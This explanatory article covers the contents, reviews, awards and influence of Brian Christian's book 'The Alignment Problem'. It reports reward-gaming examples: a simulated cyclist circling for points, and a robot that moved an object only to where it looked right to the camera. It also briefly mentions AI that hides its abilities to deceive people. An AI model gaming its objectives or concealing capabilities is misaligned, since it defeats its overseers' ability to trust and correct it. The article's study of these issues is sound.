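# Reception, awards and influence of Brian Christian's "The Alignment Problem"

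## What is "The Alignment Problem", and what does it say?

*The Alignment Problem: Machine Learning and Human Values* is a non-fiction book by the American writer Brian Christian. W. W. Norton published it in the United States on 6 October 2020. It is about machine learning, in which systems learn from data or experience instead of following a programmer's rules. Christian (2020) defines the alignment problem as the problem of ensuring that such a system captures people's values, understands what they mean and does what they want. Jorge Arango's overview quotes a plainer statement of the book's theme: "how exactly — and what exactly — we are trying to teach them".

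Christian studied computer science and philosophy at Brown University and had already written two popular books on what computing teaches people about themselves. *The Most Human Human* (2011) is about conversation and the Turing test, and *Algorithms to Live By* (2016), written with the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, is about decisions. Christian told Polhemus (2020), in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*, that *The Alignment Problem* drew on four years of research and about 100 interviews with machine-learning researchers. He is also an affiliate of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and the book covers some of his colleagues' work. CHAI's *Brian Christian Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020) lists 16 of the centre's researchers whose work appears in it, including Griffiths and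 the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

### The gap Christian saw in 2016

Two research communities worry about what machine-learning systems do. AI ethics researchers study the fairness, accountability and transparency of AI systems, and the harm and concentration of power these systems cause now. A typical question is whether a risk score that courts use in bail decisions treats Black and white defendants alike. AI safety researchers study systems that behave in unintended and dangerous ways, including future systems far more capable than people. Some safety researchers fear an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

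When Christian began full-time work on the book, in the summer and autumn of 2016, each community had a well-known popular book. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* warned of long-term existential risk from AI, and the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* warned about the algorithms that already sort and score people. In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Christian compared both books to pulling a fire alarm and said he wanted to write about "what comes after we've broken the glass and pulled the red handle".

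That same summer, the news organisation ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and a group of AI researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper turned abstract worries into tasks that machine-learning researchers could start on. Christian recalled that in 2016, people who said they worked on safety got puzzled looks at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A year later the conference had a day-long workshop on the subject. He also suspected that the two communities were working on one project, but the people he asked were split about evenly on this.

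Christian also told Wiblin and Harris that plenty of people were discussing machine learning in public but no one was explaining how it worked, so he built a crash course into the book. In *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian*, Hamilton (2024) reports that Christian had in mind readers such as a judge who suddenly has to use risk scores after decades on the bench, or a doctor faced with a diagnostic model that is impressive but unreliable. The crash course is why the book spends so many pages on pigeons, monkeys and the 1940s, even though it is about a current problem.

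### "Prophecy": representation, fairness and transparency

The prologue is about Walter Pitts, a homeless teenager and prodigy in logic, and Warren McCulloch, the neurologist who became a kind of foster father to him. In the early 1940s they described a simplified nerve cell that adds up its inputs and fires if the sum passes a threshold. SuperSummary's study guide *The Alignment Problem* quotes the passage on why this mattered. A cell computes a logical "or" if its threshold is low enough for any single input to trigger it, and "and" if the threshold is so high that all the inputs must be active. A network with enough of these cells, properly wired, can carry out any operation in logic. The prologue is followed by three parts of three chapters each.

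"Prophecy" is about systems that predict and classify. Its first chapter, "Representation", runs from Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, an early learning machine, to AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. Christian describes failures that began with the training data: Google Photos labelled two Black people as gorillas, facial recognition worked badly on minorities, and language models absorbed gender stereotypes from their training text.

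The chapter "Fairness" covers the dispute over the COMPAS risk score and the mathematics that came out of it. If one group of defendants is rearrested more often than another, an imperfect risk score cannot both mean the same probability of rearrest in each group and produce the same rates of false alarms and misses in both groups. Both demands are reasonable, but more data will not reconcile them, so somebody has to choose between them.

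The third chapter, "Transparency", contains the pneumonia case. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the first-hand account. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one set of records, the network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

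Another model in the project learned rules that a person could read. One night a researcher named Ambrosino noticed that one of its rules classed pneumonia patients with a history of asthma as low-risk. He showed it to Rich Caruana, who worked on the neural network, and the two took it to the doctors on the project. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia patients that they sent asthmatics straight to hospital, usually into intensive care. This care worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other pneumonia patients.

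The records showed patients' outcomes after treatment, and the model could not separate the effect of a patient's condition from the effect of the care. Because asthma was correlated with survival, the model treated it as a sign of lower risk. A hospital that used the model to decide on admissions would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had made them appear low-risk.

People often retell this as a story about a neural network, but nobody saw the asthma rule in the network itself. Caruana inferred that the network must have learned it because the simpler model had. Caruana and colleagues explain that they rejected the network because it might have learned other patterns that nobody could see. If pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia. Asthma alone could have been handled in ways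 such as retraining the network without the asthmatic patients or removing asthma from the inputs. The project chose logistic regression instead of the network. That model had also learned the asthma rule, but as a single number whose sign a person could change.

Two decades later, Caruana returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients, using a newer kind of model that adds up a separate, readable curve for each medical fact, plus a few for pairs of facts. The asthma effect appeared again, as did similar effects for chest pain and chronic lung disease, probably for the same reason. The readable model scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and the less readable methods in the comparison. The margins are small, but on these data doctors would have lost no accuracy by using a model they could inspect. In a passage of the book quoted in Rohin Shah's 2020 summary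 for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Caruana thanks God that "we didn't ship the neural net".

### "Agency": reinforcement, shaping and curiosity

The second part moves from systems that predict to systems that act. In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") tries out actions, collects points called rewards, and gradually learns to behave in ways that earn more of them. This is difficult because a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. "Reinforcement" explains a method from the 1970s and 1980s called temporal-difference learning, in which the agent learns from changes in its own forecast. For example, a forecaster who lowers the chance of rain on Friday from 80% on Monday to 60% on Tuesday can learn from the change without waiting for Friday. Dopamine cells in monkeys had puzzled neuroscientists because they fired when the animal found unexpected fruit but stopped once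 the fruit was routine. Peter Dayan and his colleagues recognised the pattern as temporal-difference learning, and Christian treats this as evidence that machine learning researchers had arrived at a method that had already evolved in animals.

"Shaping" covers what to do when an agent never reaches a reward by chance. The psychologist B. F. Skinner ran into this problem when he tried to teach a pigeon to bowl. He waited for the bird to swipe at the ball, but it never did. He then rewarded anything slightly like a swipe, starting with a glance at the ball, and within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball around. Programmers do much the same when they add small rewards for progress.

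The bicycle shows how this goes wrong. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated rider two tasks at once, staying upright and reaching a particular place. Rewarding only arrival would have been useless, since a beginner that falls over never arrives, so they also rewarded it for moving towards the goal. As Christian tells it, the researchers returned from a long weekend to find the program riding in circles as fast as it could.

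Suppose, for illustration, that the rider earns one point for every metre it gets closer to a distant goal, loses nothing for moving away, and gets 100 points for arriving. Each lap of a circle ten metres across brings it ten metres closer and then takes it ten metres back, so it earns ten points a lap. After ten laps the rider has earned as much as it would for arriving, and it can keep circling for ever without learning to ride in a straight line.

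The solution is to subtract a point for every metre lost, so that a full lap earns no net points. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) generalises this. Each state *s* of the world has a fixed value Φ(*s*), such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives an extra reward of γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. If γ is 1, the extra rewards along any route add up to the end point's value minus the starting point's, so a route that returns to its start earns no net extra reward. Extra rewards of this form leave the best behaviour unchanged. In Christian's summary, one should reward states of the world, not actions. He illustrates this with Griffiths's small daughter, who won praise for sweeping the floor and promptly tipped the rubbish back out so that she could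 sweep it again.

The rule prevents one kind of mistake, but it doesn't help a designer whose main reward is wrong. Christian agreed with his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, that fixing rewards by hand is a game of whack-a-mole. The same chapter describes how Dave Ackley and Michael Littman let simulated creatures evolve their own rewards. Many evolved a liking for trees, where predators could not reach them. This helped them only while they were bad at pursuing what they liked. As they aged they got better at it, until they never left the trees and starved.

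The chapter on curiosity describes agents that are rewarded for seeing something new. A DeepMind program that beat people at many Atari games scored zero at *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to get a long sequence of actions right before earning any points. An agent that earned extra points for unfamiliar images could play most of the game. But rewarding novelty can also fail. When researchers put a television screen in a maze, a novelty-seeking agent stopped in front of it and stayed there.

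### "Normativity": imitation, inference and uncertainty

Shah says the first two parts are largely about getting systems to pursue their objectives well, while the last is about giving them the objectives people actually have, which people often cannot state. The chapter "Imitation" is about machines that learn by copying people. It opens with the old belief that apes are gifted mimics, which recent research disputes, according to SuperSummary. It also covers ALVINN, a program that learned to steer a vehicle from a human driver in the early 1990s. A machine that learns this way has trouble once it drifts into a situation its teacher never got into.

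"Inference" starts from the fact that children of about 18 months will open a cupboard for an adult whose hands are full. They work out the adult's goal from the adult's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning similarly uses a person's behaviour to estimate the rewards they seem to be pursuing. In a related experiment, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. After about an hour of these choices, the robot could do backflips, though nobody had written a definition of one.

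In the last chapter, "Uncertainty", Christian argues that machines should be uncertain about their instructions. Under one proposal, a system would treat even an explicit reward only as evidence of what its designers want, and would check with them in situations they had not foreseen. But deference has limits. Christian imagines a driver who knocks the autopilot's off switch with an elbow while reaching for a drink, in which case the car should probably keep steering.

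### Why both examples count as failures of alignment

Each system did well by the measure its designers had set. The pneumonia models predicted deaths accurately, and the rider collected its points. But the doctors needed to know who would die without hospital care, and their records showed only who had died after receiving it. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted a rider that would reach its destination, but they rewarded it for getting closer. In both cases people substituted something measurable for what they wanted, and the system learned the substitute. Christian's definition covers both cases because it depends on whether a system does what people want. He told Wiblin and Harris that it applies equally to a parole formula with six parameters and to a language model with 100 billion.

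The definition is broad and covers faults that engineers would fix in different ways. The bicycle is a textbook case of what DeepMind (2020) calls specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. The pneumonia model made correct predictions for patients who got the usual care, without exploiting a loophole, but it would have been dangerous for a hospital to use those predictions to decide who should get that care. Randløv and Alstrøm could easily see that their rider was going in circles, and a better reward formula would stop it. The asthma problem, which no formula would have revealed, came to light because one model was readable and the doctors present knew how their own hospitals treated asthmatics.

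## How did the press judge the book, and what honours did it receive?

The general press received the book warmly. Within three weeks of publication, David Shaywitz, a physician-scientist who lectures at Harvard Medical School, reviewed it in the Wall Street Journal, opening with the asthma story. Shaywitz (2020), in *‘The Alignment Problem’ Review*, called the book "nuanced and captivating" and valued it as a survey of the state of machine learning. He took his definition of the alignment problem from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who distinguished the purpose people put into a machine from the purpose they really desire.

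Shaywitz told the pneumonia story slightly wrong. The models only predicted who would die, but he wrote that the computer was trying to optimise patients' survival and made a bad recommendation. A reader might think the program had compared treatments and picked the wrong one.

### What the first reviewers praised

Shaywitz and the anonymous reviewer for Kirkus Reviews, an American book-review magazine, picked out the same example of bias. A program reads a vast amount of text and gives each word a list of numbers, called a word embedding, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. People can then do arithmetic with words, and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a result closest to "queen". The same steps turn "doctor" into "nurse" and "shopkeeper" into "housewife". The Kirkus review praised *The Alignment Problem* as "technically rich but accessible", but gave the doctor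 example in the wrong order, as "man" minus "doctor" plus "woman".

The Kirkus reviewer concluded that algorithms reflect people's own biases, then discussed how machines might learn better. Alan Turing had wondered why programmers modelled their machines on adults rather than children, who learn from accidents and by copying. Shaywitz put more of the blame on the programmers for not seriously considering their models' shortcomings.

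He also spent longer on the later chapters. One of his examples is a self-driving car that learns from an expert. The expert can handle a road along a cliff, but the car may never drive as well, so it should take the inland route. It is unlikely to learn that caution by copying. He pointed out that machines that infer people's values from their behaviour, such as their browser history, might learn how people are rather than how they want to be.

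The book-trade magazine *Publishers Weekly* reviewed *The Alignment Problem* on 13 July 2020, almost three months before it came out. Its reviewer called the research scrupulous and the book a helpful guide for lay readers. The reviewer mentioned facial recognition, which does particularly badly on Black women, and the risk scores that American courts had adopted without much auditing. The reviewer also found it refreshing that Christian did not end the book in gloom, because a new group of computer scientists was working on these problems.

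None of the three reviewers found fault with the book. They wrote almost entirely about systems already in use, and none mentioned existential risk, although Christian had set out to treat it as part of the same subject. Someone who read only these reviews would have thought the book was about biased and badly specified software.

Christian's web page for *The Alignment Problem* also quotes one word, "superb", from the mathematician Hannah Fry in The New Yorker, which is too little to show what she thought of the argument. The page quotes praise for the book's research and writing from the scientific journal Nature, where the computer scientist Virginia Dignum reviewed it favourably.

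### Recto's wish for more philosophy

In *The Alignment Problem by Brian Christian*, a review on his own website, Rolph Recto (2021) admired the book's history, above all the chapter on how a method from computer science explains what dopamine does in the brain. But he thought that both Christian and the researchers he describes could learn more from philosophy. Recto had seen more than one paper on algorithmic fairness cite John Rawls's classic of political philosophy, *A Theory of Justice*, and then ignore what it says. He also thought that researchers' trouble writing down a machine's goals repeats an older debate about whether beliefs and desires exist in the mind as explicit symbols.

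His best example is the simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from people's choices between video clips. Recto preferred a view he took from Ludwig Wittgenstein, that a word's meaning lies in how people use it, to seeing this training as a workaround until somebody properly defines a backflip. On Recto's view, there may be no full definition of "kindness" to find, and both people and machines learn it from examples and demonstrations.

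Recto credited Christian with discussing ethics, and the book has more philosophy than the complaint might suggest. For instance, Shaywitz's cliff road illustrates a dispute among moral philosophers. Possibilists hold that people should set out on the best course open to them, while actualists hold that they should allow for the mistakes they would make along the way. The complaint is stronger for the chapter on fairness, because choosing between rival definitions of a fair risk score is a question of justice, and political philosophers have written extensively about how to argue about justice.

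Recto was not worried about existential risk from "paperclip maximizers", hypothetical machines that turn everything into paperclips because they were told to make them. He was more troubled by the book's warning, near the end, that people may reshape the world to fit their models until the models come true. Shaywitz closed his review with the same passage and agreed with Christian that people must attend to what they cannot easily quantify.

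### The later recommendations

On 4 June 2021, the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Christian on his New York Times podcast. Klein introduced *The Alignment Problem* as "the best book on the key technical and moral questions of A.I." that he had read (The New York Times, *If ‘All Models Are Wrong’*, 2021). They discussed how governments and companies use machine learning, how to regulate algorithms and how AI reflects inequality, according to CHAI's *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show* (2021). CHAI called Klein's words a review, but they were a host's introduction of his guest. The praise may well be sincere, but such an introduction is unlikely to discuss a book's weaknesses.

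In November 2021, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, included *The Alignment Problem* in a list for the business magazine Fast Company of five books that had inspired him that year. Carnevale (2021), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella offers reading list for tech and leadership knowledge*, lists the other four as a biography of the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, a book by the designer Buckminster Fuller, one on diversity in groups, and one on economic growth through "creative destruction". Christian's page for *The Alignment Problem* quotes Nadella as calling the book "clear and compelling" and praising its move from theory to practice. Carnevale adds that the five books "in some way" helped shape how Nadella leads Microsoft, but mentions no decision he made because of Christian's book.

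On 31 January 2024 The New York Times published the writer Stephen Marche's list of the five best books about AI, which ranked *The Alignment Problem* first. "If you're going to read one book on artificial intelligence, this is the one," Marche wrote. Norton put the sentence at the top of its British page for the book. Atlantic Books, the British publisher, also uses it in promotion, but credits it to the New York Times without naming Marche, which makes his choice look like the newspaper's.

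Isaac Kohane, who chairs the Harvard department where Shaywitz lectures, also recommended *The Alignment Problem* on the university's news site. He liked how Christian uses stories to explain technical ideas.

### Has the book dated?

Marche made his choice 14 months after the release of ChatGPT, although the book does not explain how chatbots produce their answers. Christian's manuscript went to the editor in October 2019, and its account of language covers word embeddings, not the transformer models behind today's chatbots. An embedding of the kind in the book gives each word one fixed list of numbers, so "bank" has the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. A transformer recalculates each word's numbers from the words around it, and a chatbot uses the result to predict what comes next.

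A less obvious change is in who controls the machine. GPT-3, a large language model from the company OpenAI, came out a few months before the book. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that he was surprised how far OpenAI had got by enlarging an existing design. He also pointed out that many theoretical papers on alignment are about whether a robot will do what the human who builds it has in mind. People who use GPT-3 are not in the builder's position, because OpenAI runs the model and can cut off their access, and they cannot retrain it as they like. Much of the research in the last part of the book starts from a similar pairing of builder and robot, and deals less with systems whose owner and users want different things.

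In reply to the criticism that the book is dated, Christian says that the research agenda still holds. The backflip experiment supports him. In a passage that Recto quotes, Christian imagines replacing "backflip" with "helpfulness" or "kindness", and the AI researcher Jan Leike answers that this is the whole point. Companies later did much the same with chatbots, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

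In 2024 Christian told Hamilton that this method had worked better than he would have imagined even a couple of years earlier. He said the same of Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. But he said nobody knew how well either would work on more capable models, and that there was still the political question of whose values developers should align a system to.

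The book has aged unevenly. Its account of language software is dated, but the proof about risk scores does not depend on any particular software, and the backflip experiment matters more now than it did in 2020. Marche's ranking is evidence that the book was still a good introduction in early 2024, but it is weaker evidence for readers today because it is almost three years old.

### The Los Angeles Times prize

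The book was one of five finalists for the 2020 Los Angeles Times Book Prize in science and technology, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Isabel Wilkerson, Jacob Soboroff, Akwaeke Emezi among L.A. Times Book Prize finalists* (2021). It was the only finalist about AI. The prize went to *The Smallest Lights in the Universe*, a memoir by the astronomer Sara Seager, on 16 April 2021. The other finalists were Lulu Miller's *Why Fish Don't Exist*, Ainissa Ramirez's *The Alchemy of Us* and Patrik Svensson's *The Book of Eels*. Publishers Weekly counted 56 shortlisted books across the prize's 12 categories that year.

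### The Schmidt award

In 2022 Christian won one of the first Eric and Wendy Schmidt Awards for Excellence in Science Communication. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private institutions that advise the country on science, give the awards. Most of the money comes from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The awards are for creative, original work that explains issues and advances in science, engineering or medicine to the general public, with a focus on "emerging leaders" in the field (Suda, 2022, *New Awards in Science Communication Totaling $600,000 Annually Launched by Schmidt Futures*).

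The 24 awards fall into six categories, each with one top prize of $40,000 and three awards of $20,000. Half of the awards go to research scientists and half to journalists. Schmidt Futures also promised the winners training. Its chief scientist, Stuart Feldman, hoped the awards would lead to more support for research funding and to evidence-based policies.

The National Academies (2022) received 550 entries for the first round, about 23 for every award. A committee under Leah Jamieson, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, chose the winners. Christian received one of the $20,000 awards in the freelance journalist category. The top prize in that category went to Ben Rawlence for *The Treeline*, a book about forests and the future of life on Earth. The announcement includes the judges' comments on the six top winners but none on Christian.

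It also doesn't name the work that won him the award. CHAI's *Brian Christian’s “The Alignment Problem” wins the Excellence in Science Communication Award* (2022) identifies it as the book. The competition was for work that came out between January 2021 and February 2022, but Norton had published the hardback in October 2020. Atlantic Books published the British edition on 21 January 2021, and Norton's paperback followed that autumn. Either would have met the date requirement, but neither the National Academies nor CHAI mentions an edition.

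The award is good evidence that a committee with scientific expertise thought Christian explained his subject unusually well. Because the criteria are about communication, it does not establish that he is right to treat present bias and long-term danger as one problem, and it does not commit the National Academies to his views. Christian competed only with other freelance journalists. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg won a $20,000 award that year in a separate category for established researchers.

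### Endorsements and sales

Reviews and recommendations are easy to confuse with endorsements. A newspaper or magazine chooses which books to review and can print a negative review. An endorsement is praise used to promote a book. Publishers often ask for endorsements before publication and have no reason to print lukewarm ones.

Norton's page for *The Alignment Problem* has nine quotations under the heading "Reviews", but only the ones from The Wall Street Journal and Kirkus come from reviews. The other seven are endorsements by well-known people, including Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger and cosmologist Martin Rees. Stuart Russell, an authority on AI, calls the book essential reading, but the book describes his work, and Christian is an affiliate of his research centre.

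The endorsements still show what different readers found in the book. Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, praises Christian's account of the "AI fairness" community. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, describes the book as being about how humanity came to create "a successor for itself".

The Publishers Weekly reviewer wrote that lay readers would find *The Alignment Problem* a helpful guide to an urgent problem in tech. Christian's page for the book quotes this as "A helpful guide to an urgent problem", without the reference to lay readers.

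The book's sales are harder to establish. Hamilton includes it in a "bestselling series" with Christian's two earlier books, without giving the number of copies sold. Norton calls Christian a best-selling author, but he already was one before this book. According to his Goodreads biography, his work has appeared in nineteen languages, a figure that covers everything he has written.

Five months after publication, Christian told Wiblin and Harris that computer scientists were among the book's most enthusiastic readers, although they already knew much of the story. Data scientists had taken an interest too. He thought this was because ordinary companies, even one that sells glasses online, now had to worry about biased data and what their systems were optimising.

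## Did the book bring AI ethics and AI safety closer together?

Readers in both communities praised the book, but there is little sign that the communities have moved closer. Christian's interviewees had split about evenly over his hunch that the two were "part of the same project". He told Wiblin and Harris that one who agreed was Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and now runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei thought that fairness and safety were closely related even at a technical level, and that too few people appreciated this. By 2021 Christian believed that more people had come to accept the idea than had turned against it.

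### What the two fields share

A good example is the 2018 accident in which a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. As Christian understands it, the pedestrians in the car's training data all crossed at intersections and crosswalks. The software put every object into exactly one category, and it switched between "cyclist" and "pedestrian" tens of times a second, recalculating her likely path from scratch each time. Most human drivers would have braked if they couldn't tell what was in front of them.

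An ethics researcher would recognise the gap in the data, which Christian compares to image recognition that works badly on women of colour. A safety researcher would recognise a problem that *Concrete Problems* lists, in which a system acts confidently in a situation unlike the ones it learned from. Both would want a program that can detect when it is in such a situation.

But Christian mentions other causes. Uber had overridden the car's ordinary automatic braking and cut the safety staff in each car from two people to one, and the one in this car was apparently distracted. Better training data would not have changed either decision. AI ethics and AI safety clearly share technical problems, but a company's choices about staffing and risk are harder to treat as a fault in machine learning.

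### Present harms as an "on-ramp"

Christian deliberately opened the book with biased software. He called it an "on-ramp" for people who had never thought seriously about the safety of self-driving cars, let alone of machines as capable as people. Someone who can picture a defendant in jail because a program learned from the wrong data can then picture a more powerful system making a worse mistake of the same kind. He thought the field could maybe retire thought experiments such as the paperclip maximiser, because it now had real catastrophes to point to.

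Christian also avoided open argument, instead telling a series of stories and hoping readers would reach the conclusion themselves. He was not very motivated to interview people who thought human-level AI was a century away, and he assumed that people who weren't worried wouldn't read the book anyway. This makes the book pleasant to read, but readers who side with the doubtful half of his interviewees will find little direct argument to test.

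The order of the chapters creates another difficulty. It makes unfair bail decisions a lead-in to other topics, but for researchers who study those decisions, they are the main subject. Readers can also take up only the part of the book they like. The first press reviewers focused on present-day software, while Wiblin skipped the first third of the book in the interview, partly because he expected his listeners to know those issues from the news.

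### How safety readers took it

Several reviewers with an interest in AI safety liked the book, including two who had expected not to. The blogger Peter McCluskey thinks that most writers who concentrate on existing AI miss how large a catastrophe smarter machines could cause. He respected the book much more than he had expected to, because Christian arranges the failures of today's AI so that readers start to wonder whether they are signs of a much larger problem. McCluskey recommended it to almost anyone as an introduction to AI risk, though he found it hard to tell how serious Christian thinks the danger is.

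McCluskey had two complaints. He suspected that training a system on easy examples before hard ones mostly makes up for weak systems, and will matter less as computing power grows. He also disliked Christian's suggestion that people should have a legal right to see and change companies' models of their preferences, so that a recovering alcoholic could stop seeing alcohol advertisements. He thought Facebook would have to make its system cruder to comply.

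A machine-learning practitioner who writes as "lsusr" admitted to approaching the book with a grievance and combed it for mistakes. lsusr was tired of weak arguments about superintelligence that nobody could check, and expected more of them. Instead, lsusr found that most of the book's ideas had passed practical tests. lsusr also thought Christian had forgotten that people learn by example, then found a whole chapter on imitation. LessWrong, an online forum where much of the safety community gathers, paid for the review.

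People who read the same chapters may still disagree about them. In the same review, lsusr concluded from the material on fairness that replacing judges whose racism is hidden with algorithms whose racism is visible would be a giant step forward, because people can at least debug an algorithm. Many ethics researchers would dispute that conclusion.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the book for safety researchers, already knew most of its ideas but enjoyed learning how people had arrived at them. He compared the book to a well-organised literature survey that is also fun to read. He noticed that Christian does not always connect his examples to the concepts safety researchers use. For instance, the simulated creatures that starved in their trees illustrate the problem of inner alignment. Evolution selected the creatures for reproducing, but the goal they learned was to be near trees. Newcomers,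 unlike specialists, may miss the connection.

Wiblin pointed out a more serious gap in the book, which mentions only briefly that an AI system might deceive people, for example by hiding its abilities until nobody can stop it. Christian replied that he was more worried, for now, about "bullshit". A liar has to know the truth, guess what the listener believes and want the listener to believe something false, while a bullshitter says whatever works. He gave the example of an OpenAI robot that was supposed to move an object to a certain point but moved it to a place that only looked right from the camera's angle, without any plan to trick anyone. Christian expected "a long slog" through failures like this before deception became the main worry.

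He also hoped researchers would be able to detect when a model is lying. They can ask a model a question, reset it, ask another and compare the answers, which nobody can do with a human witness. But he thought the tools for looking inside models were about five years behind the newest systems.

Later research gives Christian a partial defence. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) counted 2,182 safety papers at ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025, and only 14 were mainly about scheming and deception, so an author in 2020 had little conference research on the subject to report. But a count of papers can't show whether models deceive people, and deception has since become central to descriptions of the field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) puts "deceptive or scheming behaviors" alongside existential risk in its short definition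 of AI safety. Readers who want to follow the current debate about deception will need another book.

### How ethics readers took it

In her endorsement on Norton's page for *The Alignment Problem*, Cathy O'Neil credits Christian with covering the fairness community's roots in science, philosophy and activism, as well as its "philosophical quandaries and limitations". She does not mention long-term danger or the idea that AI ethics and AI safety are one field. Stuart Russell's endorsement is broader, recommending the book to anyone who wants to know where the world is heading. But Russell is less independent than O'Neil, because he and Christian are connected through his research centre and were already discussing alignment in 2014.

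Virginia Dignum, who works on responsible AI, reviewed the book in Nature in May 2021 together with Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, which is about the mines, low-paid work and political power behind the technology. Her review was favourable, but she called for education and social change over technical fixes. She also asked who "we" are, a question that arises because Christian defines alignment by what people want, and people want different things.

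Christian's page for *The Alignment Problem* quotes praise from *Nature*, "Meticulously researched and superbly written". That praise was for both books, so it is weaker evidence of what Dignum thought of Christian's argument than it appears.

Christian had planned to deal with part of Dignum's question. Two months before the review came out, he told Wiblin that he had intended to include a tenth chapter, about people whose preferences conflict. It would have drawn on social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. He left it out because he ran out of time and space, and the manuscript was already about 18 months late.

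Suppose three people rank three possible chatbot answers. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever answer the chatbot gives, a majority would rather have had a different one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings, including majority voting, can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One of these is that the group's choice between A and B should not depend on what people think of C.

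Even a good chapter on social choice theory would have answered only part of Dignum's question. The theory starts with a set of people whose preferences count, and much of the dispute is about who belongs in that set and who decides.

Christian came close to this point when he described climate change as an alignment problem. He argued that societies pursued profit and economic growth and left things like the sea level out of the goal. Wiblin objected that people have known about the mistake for ages, and that it continues because some groups gain from it and the people it harms are losing the political fight. Christian called this "totally fair". A better description of the goal does not help much if the people in charge prefer the old one. Christian later acknowledged to Hamilton that whose values count is a political question.

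Ethics scholars seem to have published little criticism of Christian's book itself, but they have written more about the general idea of alignment. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. According to a December 2022 column in Quanta Magazine, it was unclear whether methods like the backflip experiment could teach machines subtle human values, though Christian was optimistic.

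LaCroix, a philosopher, also wrote a 2025 textbook that agrees with half of Christian's thesis. Nyrup (2026) explains in *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* that LaCroix counts bias and opaque software as alignment problems but does not base his case on future superintelligence. In his account, the problem can arise whenever a person hands a task to a machine. The machine may pursue a poor stand-in for the person's goal, the person may not know enough about the machine, or several people with different goals may depend on the machine.

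Nyrup accepts much of this but thinks LaCroix applies it too broadly. Suppose a child dies in a mine that supplies minerals for computer chips. The child never gave a machine any task, and her exclusion is part of the injustice. Nyrup doubts that it helps to call this a problem of delegating tasks. The objection also applies to Christian's thesis, because much of what Crawford describes in *Atlas of AI* would still be wrong if every machine did exactly what its users wanted.

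### Relations between the communities since 2020

The quarrel became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Russell, who had endorsed Christian's book, signed the letter, and Jaan Tallinn, who had also endorsed it, had co-founded the institute. Within days, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and three co-authors replied that the letter focused on imagined future risks and ignored the harm that AI companies were already doing.

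Roytburg and Miller play down this dispute by citing broad support for the pause as common ground between the communities. Silva quotes two remarks from the same year that show how far apart people were. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, another co-founder of the institute, said that after human extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called the prospect of machines replacing people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

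Such exchanges rest on what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that work on unlikely future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI harms now. Christian's thesis does not rebut this argument, because two groups can share every technical problem and still compete for funding. His own answer in 2021 was that the safety field was tiny, and he thought it was "crazy" to tell the several dozen people working on long-term risks to think about something else. That answer is much weaker now that the field has grown. By Silva's count, leading conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, when safety overtook ethics (1,213 papers) for the first time.

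Christian also told Wiblin that safety and fairness researchers were writing more papers together. Roytburg and Miller offer the most direct evidence on this. They searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 for terms typical of each field, had a language model check the matches, and kept 6,442 papers. About 46% had only ethics terms, 45% had only safety terms and 9.5% had both. They labelled the authors by the terms in their papers and looked at who had worked with whom.

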